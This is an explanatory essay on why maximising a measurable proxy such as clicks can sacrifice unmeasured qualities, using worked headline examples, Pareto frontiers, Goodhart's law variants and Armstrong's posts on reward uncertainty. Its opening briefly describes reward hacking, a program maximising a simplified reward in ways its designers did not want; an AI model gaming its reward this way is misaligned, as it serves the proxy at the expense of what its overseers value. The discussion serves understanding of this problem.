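# Why maximising a measurable proxy can sacrifice what people value

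## The measured outcome, the judged quality and the two best options

People, organisations and computer programs often choose among options by comparing a single number. Governments compare gross domestic product, schools compare test scores, and websites compare clicks. The number is usually a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, such as welfare or education. An optimiser is anything that searches a set of options for the one with the highest value of some quantity. When that quantity is a proxy, people who also care about something it leaves out may prefer a different option from the one the optimiser returns. Several disciplines have encountered this problem separately. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth connects Goodhart's law, from economics, with "reward hacking", the machine-learning term for a program maximising a simplified reward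 in ways its designers did not want.

The smallest model of the problem needs two quantities. The measured outcome, M, is what the optimiser scores and maximises: clicks, say, or the milk yield of a herd. The judged quality, H, is something people value and can assess by judgement, but which the score omits, such as the honesty of a headline or the health of the cows. Combined utility, U, is the value people place on an option when both count. In the simplest case

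U = M + λH,

where the weight λ (lambda) is the number of units of M that people would give up for one more unit of H. The weight depends on the units. If λ is 0.5 when judges mark H out of 100, it becomes 5 when they mark the same quality out of 10, so a small λ does not by itself mean that people care little about H.

### Five headlines

Suppose a news site has five candidate headlines for an article and can run only one. M is the number of clicks per thousand readers. H is an editor's score out of 100 for how faithfully the headline describes the article. The figures are invented, and the last column uses λ = 0.5, which means the editor would give up half a click per thousand readers for one more point of H.

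| Headline | M | H | U = M + 0.5H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 110 |
| B | 97 | 60 | 127 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 130 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 115 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 95 |

One option dominates another when it scores at least as high on both M and H and higher on at least one. C dominates E, with 90 clicks against 60 and a mark of 80 against 70. D also dominates E. Nobody who wants more of both would run E, whatever weight they put on the editor's marks. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A, B, C and D. Moving from one of these four to another always raises one score and lowers the other.

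The argmax of a quantity is the option at which that quantity is highest, and the maximum is its value there. The argmax of M is headline A, where M reaches its maximum of 100. A site that maximises clicks runs A, which has a combined utility U of 110. The argmax of U is headline C, where U is 130.

That answer depends on λ. Moving from A to B gives up 3 clicks for 40 marks, or 0.075 clicks per mark. An editor willing to give up more than that for a mark should choose B over A. Setting the two utilities equal, 100 + 20λ = 97 + 60λ, also gives λ = 0.075. Moving from B to C gives up 7 clicks for 20 marks, or 0.35 clicks per mark, and moving from C to D gives up 20 clicks for 10 marks, or 2 clicks per mark. So A is best for weights up to 0.075, B from there up to 0.35, C up to 2, and D above that, with a tie at each boundary. Each of the four is best over its own range of weights because the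 number of clicks given up per mark rises at every step along the frontier.

Hardly anyone knows their own λ to two decimal places, and with these ranges the editor does not need to. Any weight between 0.35 and 2 leads to C, and the top of that range is almost six times the bottom. The click-maximiser's headline is right only for someone who would not give up even a tenth of a click for an extra mark.

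Across the five headlines, the correlation between M and U (at λ = 0.5) is about 0.65, but the two peak at different headlines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that the policy maximising the proxy also maximises the target. The paper adds that this does not make every proxy harmful. In the table, for example, the click-maximiser and the editor choose the same headline when λ is small enough.

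### Divergence, shortfall and deterioration

People who complain about proxies often conflate claims that need different evidence. Here p is the option the proxy selects, b is the option with the highest combined utility, and s is the situation before anyone optimised.

- Divergence: p and b are different options.
- Shortfall: the amount U(b) − U(p).
- Deterioration: U(p) is lower than U(s).

We learn very little about the size of the shortfall from the fact that the proxy picks an option other than the best one. At λ = 0.5, the proxy picks headline A but the best headline is C, and the shortfall is 130 − 110 = 20. At λ = 0.08, the best headline is B, with 101.8, and A scores 101.6, so a site that runs A loses only 0.2. At λ = 1, the best headline is C again, and the shortfall is 50.

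The five rows alone don't show whether switching to A makes anything worse, because that depends on which option the site was running before. If it was running E, combined utility rises from 95 to 110. If it was running D, utility falls from 115 to 110, while a switch from B loses 17 and a switch from C loses 20. In all four cases, A is 20 below the best option, C. Maximising clicks is still a clear improvement for a site that started with E, even though a better choice was on the list. That improvement also depends on the weight λ, since a switch from E to A becomes a loss once λ exceeds 0.8.

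Neth also distinguishes shortfall from deterioration, but uses different names. "Ideal proxy loss" is the shortfall, or the best attainable utility minus the utility of the option with the highest proxy score. "Actual proxy loss" is the utility of the status quo minus the utility of that same option, and it is positive when there is deterioration. If the status quo is one of the available options, the ideal loss is at least as large as the actual loss, because the best option is at least as good as the status quo. Where several options tie for the highest proxy score, Neth suggests a worst-case reading that uses the tied option with the lowest true utility.

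His illustration uses two goods, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources allow only combinations with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither good below zero. The best point is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of roughly 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25, which is about 2.4 short of the best. This same outcome is worse for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

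The starting point is also harder to establish in practice than in Neth's model, which attributes every change in utility to the optimisation. Outside the model, utility can drop because of a natural disaster or a hostile third party while the proxy is doing some good, and a before-and-after comparison would then make the proxy look responsible for the drop. Assigning blame correctly requires estimating what would have happened without the optimiser.

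### Omission, error and gaming

The click count in the headline example is perfectly accurate, including A's 100 clicks per thousand readers, and nobody has cheated. The only problem is that the score leaves out the editor's marks. Neth calls this type of score a subset proxy, because it responds to some of the things that matter and ignores the rest. He distinguishes it from a proxy that covers everything but combines it too simply, for instance by adding two quantities without their proper weights. Such a crude formula may do no harm. The unweighted sum M + H gives the editor's marks twice their proper weight at λ = 0.5, but C still scores highest. Other proxies contain nothing people value in itself and rely wholly on a correlation with something they do value.

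Measurement error is a separate problem. Suppose the site estimates clicks from a short trial, which shows 100 for A when the true figure is 92. Then even a publisher who cares only about clicks makes a mistake by running A, because B would have drawn 97. A longer trial would correct this error but would not address the editor's objection to A, which was never about the accuracy of the count. How much harm measurement error does depends on its distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases in which optimising a noisy proxy harder stays useful, becomes useless or does harm.

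Gaming requires other people. If the site pays its writers by the click, some of them may click on their own headlines. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, analyse what happens when a statistician publishes a scoring formula, such as a credit score, and applicants can falsify the inputs with some effort. Suppose one input earns β points per unit, and overstating it by a units takes effort worth ca²/2 points to the applicant. An applicant who weighs the points gained against the effort overstates by β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each applicant adds half a unit and gains one point. Since everyone gains the same amount, the ranking does not change, and the statistician can restore accurate predictions by subtracting a point from every score. Each applicant has still put half a point's worth of effort into faking without improving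 their rank. The ranking can change when some people can fake more easily than others. An applicant with c = 1 would gain four points, and could overtake someone who deserved to rank higher.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The best-known name for these troubles, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, in *Problems of Monetary Management*, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". According to *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, central banks had been targeting whichever monetary aggregate had tracked nominal incomes most steadily, and the relationship then broke down worst for the aggregates they had chosen. The account describes Goodhart's remark as a "humorous, throwaway line".

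The phrase is now used far beyond central banking, and more broadly. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. The basketball examples below come from *New paper* (2018), a summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published alongside the paper.

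| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for the gap between score and goal | Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 ft 3 in |
| Extremal | At extreme scores the usual relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
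| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not affect the goal | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the score | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Measurement error corresponds most closely to the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as a proxy equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high score then tends to include a good deal of luck. Gaming is the adversarial variant, and their example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The causal variant requires an optimiser that intervenes in the world, so it does not arise for a site that picks from a fixed list of headlines. For example, a developer who fills a windy area with windmills may slow the wind that made the place attractive. Steele (1999),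 in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law, and that the taxonomy does not bring out several categories, many of them best described as relations between a principal and an agent. The first objection has some force, because Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect requires the relationship between the score and the goal to collapse. In the simple noise model, the score exaggerates how well the goal has been met, but a higher score still means a higher expected value of the goal.

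The table has no separate row for omission. The nearest category in Manheim and Garrabrant is an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on the metric plus some further factor X. If X is λH, this gives the formula U = M + λH. They class the result as regressional if X is distributed like the error the optimiser had assumed, and as extremal if it is distributed differently. In their basic set-up, a regulator admits only states whose score passes a threshold, and the same filter can be applied to the headlines. With a threshold of 60 clicks, all five headlines pass, and the correlation between M and U is the 0.65 given earlier. With a threshold of 90, only A, B and C remain, and the correlation is about −0.82. Among these three, headlines with more clicks get lower marks from the editor, and at λ = 0.5 the lost marks outweigh the extra clicks. These five invented data points show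 that such a reversal can happen with an exact count and no cheating, but not how common reversals are.

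## The shape of the trade-off between the two

An optimiser usually has thousands of options, or a setting that can take any value in a range, so the Pareto frontier is close to a smooth curve. The shape of that curve determines whether maximising M and maximising U lead to different options and, if they do, how large the shortfall is.

The curve is H = f(M), where f(M) is the highest judged quality, H, that anyone can get when the measured outcome is M. It slopes down because, on a frontier, more M always comes with less H. Its steepness at a point, |f′(M)|, is the amount of H people gain there per unit of M they give up.

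### The slope condition

Suppose f is concave, so that the frontier bows outward. The curve then gets steeper as M rises, and each further unit of M costs more H than the last. Combined utility along the frontier is U = M + λf(M). Someone at the highest attainable M who gives up a small amount of it gains |f′(M)| units of H for each unit of M, and those are worth λ|f′(M)| to them. The trade pays if

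λ × |f′(M)| > 1 at the highest attainable M.

When this holds, the option with the highest M is not the one with the highest U. When the product is 1 or less, giving up some M from its maximum does not raise U. Giving up more does not raise it either, because a concave frontier is no steeper at lower M. The option with the highest M then also has the highest U.

The product λ|f′(M)| does not depend on the units of H, because a change of units that raises λ lowers the steepness by the same factor. When there is divergence, the best option is the point further down the curve where the product has fallen to 1. If it never falls that far, the best option is the opposite end, where H is highest.

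Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how easily a frontier can meet the condition. His frontier is 2^x + 2^y = 20, and its steepness is 2^x/2^y, which is 19 at the point with the most happiness, about (4.25, 0). Maximising happiness alone therefore picks the wrong point for anyone who gives beauty a weight above 1/19, or about 0.05, and Neth gives it a weight of 1.

### The quarter circle

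The calculation is easiest on the frontier M² + H² = 1, with neither quantity below zero. Here f(M) = √(1 − M²), and the steepness is M/√(1 − M²), which grows without limit as M approaches 1. However small the weight on H, the two maxima differ as long as it is above zero. Setting λM/√(1 − M²) equal to 1 and squaring both sides gives λ²M² = 1 − M², so the best point is

M = 1/√(1 + λ²), H = λ/√(1 + λ²).

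Combined utility there is √(1 + λ²). Maximising M alone leads to M = 1 and H = 0, where combined utility is 1, a shortfall of √(1 + λ²) − 1.

| Weight λ | M at the best point | H at the best point | Shortfall from maximising M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.414 |

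At λ = 0.2, giving up 0.019 units of M, or about 2%, yields 0.196 of H, almost a fifth of the maximum. That much H is equivalent to 0.039 units of M, so the net gain is 0.020. An optimiser that maximises M leaves none of the judged quality, H, but its utility is less than 2% below the best attainable. Someone who reports only the lost H will make the mistake sound much larger than it is by their own weights. For small λ, the shortfall in utility is roughly λ²/2, so halving λ cuts it to about a quarter.

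Moving to the maximum M leaves people worse off than they started in even fewer cases. Suppose someone with λ = 0.2 is already on the frontier and moves to M = 1. Their combined utility U falls only if their starting M was above (1 − λ²)/(1 + λ²), or about 0.923. If they start at M = 0.6 and H = 0.8, H drops to 0 but U rises from 0.76 to 1.

When M is near its maximum, giving up a little of it raises H a lot. The first 1% of M given up raises H by 0.141, the next 1% by 0.058, and the one after that by 0.044. If θ is the angle moved along the circle from the point (1, 0), then M = cos θ and H = sin θ. For small angles, H rises by about θ, while M falls by only about θ²/2.

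The same thing happens near any smooth peak, because a small step away from the top barely lowers M. Suppose a step of size t away from the highest M loses ½kt² of M and gains gt of H, where k measures how sharp the peak is and g how fast H improves. The step that maximises M + λH is λg/k, and staying at the peak falls short of that maximum by λ²g²/(2k). This shortfall is larger when the peak is blunter and H improves faster.

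The quarter circle follows from a model in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020). A policymaker accepts or rejects many cases, each with an expected profit and an expected effect on welfare. Maximising profit means accepting every case with a profit above zero. Giving welfare a weight λ means accepting every case where profit plus λ times welfare is above zero. When λ is small, most of the decisions that change are about cases with profit close to zero, so the policymaker loses little profit on them, but their effects on welfare can be large.

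If profit and welfare are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Rolf and colleagues' formula for the best attainable utility describes a quarter circle with a radius of about 0.4 per case. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, maximising profit also brings in some welfare, and the shortfall at λ = 0.2 is about a third smaller. Rolf and colleagues also applied their method to data on roughly 40,000 videos that YouTube's recommendation algorithm had promoted. They calculated that a policy weighing both objectives could raise average video quality substantially for an "almost negligible" loss of user engagement, which is what a steep frontier near the highest M would produce.

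### Finite slopes, kinks and straight lines

Some outward-bowed frontiers are not vertical at the end. The curve H = 1 − M² has the same endpoints as the quarter circle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its steepness is 2M, which never exceeds 2. Maximising M is therefore optimal for anyone whose λ is 0.5 or less. At λ = 0.2, for example, there is no divergence, whereas there was on the quarter circle.

A frontier with corners works in a similar way. SparkNotes, a study-guide site, describes a pottery where two workers, Boris and Alicia, can together make 185 mugs and no bowls, 120 mugs and 130 bowls, or 280 bowls and no mugs, with straight lines joining the three points. On the first stretch, Boris switches to bowls and makes 2 bowls for each mug he gives up. On the second, Alicia switches and makes only 1.25 bowls for each mug. Making only mugs is best as long as a bowl is worth less than 0.5 mugs.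 Between 0.5 and 0.8, the corner at 120 mugs and 130 bowls is best, and above 0.8 both workers should make bowls. The five headlines also behave like a set of corners, which is why headline A stayed best up to a weight of 0.075.

On a straight frontier such as H = 1 − M, gaining a unit of H always means giving up one unit of M. Combined utility is λ + (1 − λ)M, where λ is the weight on H, so the end with the most M is best when λ is below 1 and the end with the most H is best when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every point ties. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a forum post about AI systems that are uncertain which reward they should pursue, contrasts this with a rounded frontier, where small errors have small effects. On a straight frontier, small errors can move the outcome to one end, but the loss need not be large. At λ = 1.01, maximising M picks the opposite end from the best one, and the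 shortfall is only 0.01. Such a jump matters much more if people's values are curved, so that losing the last of a quality hurts more than losing the first.

### Frontiers that bow inward

A robot in the same post can stay on its square or move one square left or right each turn. One reward function gives a point for each turn in the left square and another gives a point for each turn in the right square, with an unrewarded square between them. If a run is long enough for ten rewarded turns at one end, a robot that crosses to the other end spends one turn in the middle and gets only nine. It can score (10, 0), (0, 10), or a mixture such as (5, 4). Nothing dominates the mixture, because neither end beats it on both rewards. But for every λ, the mixture's combined utility of 5 + 4λ is lower than that of at least one of the ends.

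This is a small case of an inward-bowed frontier, where compromises score worse than an average of the two extremes. A smooth version is the quarter circle (1 − M)² + (1 − H)² = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which bows toward the origin. Its midpoint is about (0.29, 0.29). At λ = 1, the midpoint has a combined utility of 0.59, the lowest on the frontier, while each end has 1.

The slope condition fails on this curve because it only compares the option at M = 1 with its immediate neighbours. The curve is flat there, so λ times its steepness is zero for every λ, which would suggest that the two maxima never differ. But for any λ above 1, the option at the far end, which has the most H, is better. For a curve of any shape, or a list of separate options, the maxima differ exactly when some option's extra H, multiplied by λ, is greater than the M it gives up.

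| Shape | Example | Maximising M is also best for U when | As λ rises past that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward-bowed, vertical at the end | M² + H² = 1 | λ = 0 only | The best point moves smoothly along the curve |
| Outward-bowed, finite slope at the end | H = 1 − M² | λ is up to 0.5 | The best point moves smoothly along the curve |
| Kinked | Mugs and bowls | λ is up to 0.5 | The best point jumps to the corner, then at 0.8 to the far end |
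| Straight | H = 1 − M | λ is up to 1 | The best point jumps to the far end |
| Inward-bowed | (1 − M)² + (1 − H)² = 1 | λ is up to 1 | The best point jumps to the far end |

All five examples assume that combined utility is M + λH. At λ = 0.2 there is divergence in the first row only.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies problems with several goals, has standard results on this, but they are easy to misread because authors use "concave" and "convex" in opposite senses. Here a concave frontier bows outward. Economists usually mean the same thing, and Macmillan's *Trade-offs*, a page from an economics textbook, describes most production frontiers as "concave to the origin". Specialists in multi-objective optimisation usually minimise their objectives instead. Switching both goals from maximising to minimising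 rotates the graph by half a turn, so they call the outward-bowed frontier convex and the inward-bowed one concave. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) adds that most of the literature never formally defines the terms for frontiers. Drawing a straight line between two points on the frontier is safer than relying on the terms. If the frontier lies on the better side of the line, it bows outward between those points.

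Emmerich and Deutz state that any option that maximises a weighted sum lies on the Pareto frontier, even if some weights are zero. The proof needs every weight to be positive, because only then must a dominating option have a higher sum. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state more carefully that if a weight is zero, maximising the sum guarantees only that no other option is strictly better on every goal. Maximising M alone puts a zero weight on H, so if two headlines tie on clicks, a click-maximiser may return the one with the lower mark.

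The converse depends on the frontier's shape. On an outward-bowed frontier, every point is best for some choice of weights. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, say "(almost) all" points because they require positive weights, and some points are best only when a weight is zero. The quarter circle's endpoint (1, 0), for example, is best only at λ = 0. Miettinen, in a book on the field, proves a related result for any number of goals. In a convex problem, a point where the weighted slopes of the goals and the constraints balance is the best point overall for those weights. On an inward-bowed frontier, the same balance can mark the worst point, as it did at the midpoint of the folded circle.

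If a frontier does not bow outward, some points on it may not be best for any weights, and specialists call these points unsupported. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) cites a 1999 book by Miettinen for this limit and gives a geometric reason. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving that line outward to the last place where it touches the attainable set, which is never inside a dent.

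Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested this on two invented frontiers by trying 99 different weights on 10,001 points along each. On the inward-bowed frontier, minimising the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints. The balanced compromise scores about 0.56 on each criterion, where lower is better, so with equal weights it averages about 0.56, while either endpoint averages 0.5. On the outward-bowed frontier, the same method also selected points between the endpoints. The steepness of that frontier runs from 1/3 at one end to 8/3 at the other, so by the slope condition the best point is between the endpoints when λ is between 0.375 and 3, and at an endpoint otherwise.

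Other formulas can reach unsupported points. The Chebyshev method starts from an ideal point that combines the best M and the best H, then picks the option whose larger weighted shortfall from that ideal, on either M or H, is smallest. On the folded circle with equal weights, it picks the midpoint, which falls 0.71 short on each quantity, because each end falls 1 short on one of them. Another method maximises M subject to a minimum level of H. De Weer and colleagues show that the right minimum can recover any point on the frontier, though no option qualifies if the minimum is too high.

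If people value options at M + λH, the best option on an inward-bowed frontier is at one of its ends, so a weighted sum is correct to skip the middle. Skipping it is a problem when people's preferences are not a weighted sum, for instance because they want a decent amount of both M and H. It is also a problem when an analyst varies the weights to show a client what is available, because the client never sees the unsupported options, and the plotted frontier looks outward-bowed whatever its real shape.

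### Which premises hold in practice

The argument that maximising M gives up a lot of H for a small gain in M holds only if M and H conflict near the highest M, and they may not. Boyd and Vandenberghe call goals "noncompeting" when a single option is best on all of them, and in that case no positive weight produces divergence. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a practical example. It describes a program that evolves agent harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it act as an agent, and scores them on two objectives. On the SecRepoBench benchmark, the early generations had two harnesses on the frontier, but in the last generation one harness was best on both objectives. The paper notes that the advantage of more elaborate formulas over a weighted sum "matters only when the objectives actually trade off".

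The argument also assumes that H can be increased near the highest M with very little loss of M, because M has a smooth peak there. When the highest M lies against a hard limit, there may be no such peak. At 185 mugs, both potters are making only mugs, and each of the first bowls means making half a mug less, however few bowls they make. Increasing H can also require a large loss of M when the options are few and far apart. In these cases the slope condition, or a direct comparison of the options, still gives the right answer, but that answer may not be divergence at every weight.

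Economists usually explain the curve's outward bow by pointing out that resources are specialised, so a producer first switches over the workers and machines that lose least by switching. Another Macmillan page illustrates this with Boeing. Building the first 20 small jets means giving up 5 Dreamliners, a larger aircraft, and building the next 20 means giving up 25 more. If Boeing could build at most 40 small jets, building all 40 would be the wrong choice for anyone who valued a Dreamliner at more than 0.8 of a small jet, because building 20 fewer would allow 25 more Dreamliners.

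A more general reason for a concave frontier is that options can be mixed. Rolf and colleagues prove that the frontier is concave for any distribution of profit and welfare in their model, where a policy can accept a case with some probability rather than always or never. If a website shows one headline to half its readers and another to the rest, its average clicks and marks fall halfway between those of the two headlines, so mixing fills in any inward dent in the frontier. On the folded circle, an even mix of the two ends gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), well above the midpoint at (0.29, 0.29). Mixing only helps people who care about averages, and only when the choice is repeated or divisible, unlike a city's choice of design for a single bridge.

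Engineering provides the clearest evidence against a smooth outward bow. De Weer and colleagues studied topology optimisation, which uses software to work out where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. They found that the search has many local optima, which are designs that no small change improves. With two goals, these local optima form separate trade-off curves, and pieces of those curves make up the overall frontier. Where one curve takes over from another, the frontier can bend inward or jump. Other researchers in the field often report smooth, outward-bowed frontiers instead, and many of them used weighted sums to trace them.

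It is unclear how often this matters outside structural engineering. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that makes no assumption about the frontier's shape, in an experiment on reducing bias in a machine-learning model. The two methods produced similar frontiers, although the weighted sum had to try more combinations of weights to cover its frontier. The experiment used only one dataset, and the similarity was judged by eye from a plot, so the result is weak evidence about frontiers in general.

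### Starting inside the frontier

A more basic objection is that most real systems are not on the frontier. An organisation may have idle staff, software may have bugs, and a website may be choosing among headlines that nobody spent long on. Macmillan gives unemployment as the standard example, since an economy with unemployed workers could produce more of one good without producing less of another. The distance between a system and its frontier is called slack, and a system with slack can raise M and H together. If most systems have plenty of slack, the objection goes, a fixed trade-off is the wrong picture, and raising the score will usually help.

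Even careful optimisers can stop short of the frontier. De Weer and colleagues note that finding the true optimum in topology optimisation takes a great deal of computation, if it is possible at all, so a search may settle on a design that others beat on both goals. In the model of Rolf and colleagues, a policymaker who relies on imperfect predictions of profit and welfare faces a worse frontier than exact predictions would allow. They also show that acting on the predictions lowers combined utility by no more than the average size of the prediction errors, weighted in the same way as the two goals. Better predictions can therefore improve both outcomes without a change in the weights.

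Slack changes when the conflict begins. Suppose a system starts at (0.5, 0.3), well inside the quarter circle, and people weight M and H equally, so λ = 1 and combined utility is 0.8. M can rise to about 0.95 without reducing H, which raises combined utility to about 1.25. Raising M by the last 0.05 reduces H from 0.3 to 0. An optimiser that goes all the way to M = 1 therefore ends with a combined utility of 1, which is higher than the initial 0.8 but lower than the 1.25 it had reached before H began to fall.

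Slack is therefore a good reply to the claim that any pressure on the score must do harm. It is a weaker reply to the claim that *maximising* the score does harm, because the maximum is on the frontier by definition (or tied with a point that is), wherever the system started. Maximising can still lower the combined utility of a system with slack. A system at (0.7, 0.5) is also inside the quarter circle, but at λ = 1 maximising M lowers its combined utility from 1.2 to 1. At λ = 0.2 the same move raises it from 0.8 to 1.

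The objection also assumes that M and H will rise together because they can. If two changes raise M equally, a score that counts only M will be the same for both, even if one preserves H and the other destroys it. H may therefore start falling long before the system reaches the frontier. Past increases in both are weak evidence that the next step will also raise both, because M and H can rise together for a long time inside the frontier, and the record looks much the same whether the system is far from the frontier or about to reach it.

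## Diminishing returns

In the formula U = M + λH, the thousandth click adds as much to U as the first. But for most things people want, an extra unit is worth less to them the more they already have, and it often takes more work to produce.

### Effort, cost and value

Suppose a news site has 25 hours of staff time a week to divide between promoting its articles, which brings clicks (M), and checking them, which raises an editor's mark for accuracy (H). In the simplest case, returns are constant. Each hour of promotion brings 4 clicks per thousand readers, and each hour of checking adds 2 marks. Moving an hour from promotion to checking therefore loses 4 clicks and gains 2 marks, which is worthwhile only if λ, the value of a mark measured in clicks, is above 2. If λ is below 2, the site should spend all 25 hours on promotion, just as it would if it cared only about clicks.

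Now suppose effort spent on M has diminishing returns, so that e hours of promotion bring 20√e clicks. The full 25 hours still bring 100 clicks, but the last hour adds only about 2, so moving some time to checking raises combined utility once λ is above 1. At λ = 1.25, the best plan is to spend 16 hours on promotion, which gives a combined utility of 102.5, compared with 100 for promotion alone.

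Judged quality can also become harder to raise as it increases. In the earlier example, promotion earns 4 clicks per hour. If h hours of checking now produce 10√h marks, all 25 hours would still produce 50 marks, but the first ten minutes would produce about 4. Some checking is then worthwhile at any λ above zero. At λ = 0.8, the best plan is one hour of checking, which gives up 4 clicks for 10 marks and raises combined utility from 100 to 104. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, both goods become harder to raise in this way.

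Diminishing returns to effort and rising costs both bend the frontier outward. If the value of clicks diminishes instead, the frontier stays the same but people rank the points on it differently. Suppose every hour again brings 4 clicks or 2 marks, but people value M clicks at 10√M. A hundred clicks still count as 100, but the last one counts for only half a click. The value of e hours of promotion is 10√(4e), or 20√e, so the best division of hours is the same as when promotion became less effective, and checking is again worthwhile once λ is above 1. The staff could see promotion becoming less effective because the click count flattened. Here the count keeps rising by 4 for each hour of promotion, so someone has to judge what the clicks are worth to detect the change.

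In general, if people value the two quantities at v(M) + λw(H), giving up a little M from its maximum pays when

λ × w′(H) × |f′(M)| > v′(M),

where v′ and w′ are the values of one more unit of M and of H, and |f′(M)| is the steepness of the frontier. Diminishing value in M makes the right-hand side smaller at high M. Diminishing value in H makes the left-hand side larger when H is scarce. Either way, the two maxima differ at lower weights than before.

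Diminishing returns don't change what a click-maximiser does, because 10√M is highest wherever M is highest. They restrain an optimiser only when its objective includes something else to pursue.

### When going all the way is right

Some all-or-nothing choices are correct. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a 2019 post by Stuart Armstrong, defends them with the example of a robot that has two possible reward functions. One gives it a point for each turn it spends in the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first function and 49.9% to the second, and it cannot learn more. Its expected reward is highest if it goes left and stays there forever. This looks like a textbook case of Goodhart's law, because a gap of 0.2 percentage points has made the right square irrelevant.

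Armstrong asks whether an agent that cares only about the right square would have agreed to this plan in advance. The two functions are linear, equally easy to satisfy and mutually exclusive, so each gives no reward whenever the other gives some. Suppose the agent knows this but thinks the two functions are equally likely to end up with the higher probability. In a run with ten rewarded turns, a robot that pursues only the likelier function earns the agent 10 points or 0, an average of 5. A robot that divides its time scores 5 under one function and 4 under the other, an average of 4.5. The agent should therefore accept the all-or-nothing plan, as should one that cares only about the left square, and the loser would object only after learning the probabilities.

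This agreement shows that the gamble was fair, but that does little for people if the function they actually hold loses. The agreement also depends on the even chance, so someone who holds the correct function should refuse the gamble if that function is more likely to come second.

Armstrong then makes the returns diminish slightly. When the robot has already spent n turns in a square, its next turn there earns a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.30 after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. He also discounts later rewards, because without a discount no policy is best. With these changes, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount rate and however unlikely one of the reward functions is. The reward for staying put shrinks towards zero, so moving to the neglected square eventually offers a higher expected reward than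 staying.

"Infinitely often" still allows a very uneven split. If we ignore the turns lost in crossing, a robot that assigns 60% probability to the left function and 40% to the right will have spent about 1,650 turns on the left square by the time it has spent 100 on the right. If it assigns the right function a probability of only 1%, the left square offers the higher expected reward until the robot has spent more than 10⁴² turns there. Armstrong's result rules out permanent neglect, but when returns diminish this slowly, the robot could still neglect the right square for longer than anyone would care about.

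He uses the contrast to explain why people fear Goodhart's law. If human values were linear, he argues, an all-or-nothing outcome would be nothing to fear. People fear it because they know, at least tacitly, that twice as much friendship would not make up for losing all fun. A small change that leaves the world about as good as before would typically make it much worse if it were a million times larger.

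### Armstrong's other conditions

Diminishing returns are only one of the conditions that *When Goodharting is optimal* sets. Another is that the robot should maximise the probability-weighted average of the candidate functions instead of only the likeliest one. In the two-square case, the robot goes left under either rule. Armstrong then adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one, and another with those rewards swapped. When the left function's probability is 50.1%, the first of these has an expected reward of 0.60, against 0.50 for the left square. A robot that averages will choose it until the left function's probability passes 62.5%, whereas one that maximises only the likelier function will go left as soon as that probability passes 50%.

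Interactions between the functions can also make things worse. In a variant of the example, each function has a square that scores 1.5 under that function and −0.1 under the other. The robot then lowers the score under the less likely function. A person who holds that function would still have agreed to this in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7.

The functions also need a common scale. If one of them is much easier to satisfy, or can reach enormous values in unusual situations, the robot will put most of its effort into that one. Armstrong suggests rescaling them all, although he says every standard method introduces small distortions.

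He thinks the hardest condition to ensure is that the candidates include the correct function, without unfairly lowering its probability. A learning process that favours simple explanations will tend to give a complex set of values a lower probability, and a site that scores only clicks leaves out accuracy altogether. His earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows that diminishing returns do not solve this problem. In its example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables, all with diminishing returns. People care about 5 known variables and 100 of the others, but the agent does not know which 100. If its objective is the average of the 5 known variables, diminishing returns lead it to split the budget evenly among those 5, investing 200 in each and nothing in the rest.

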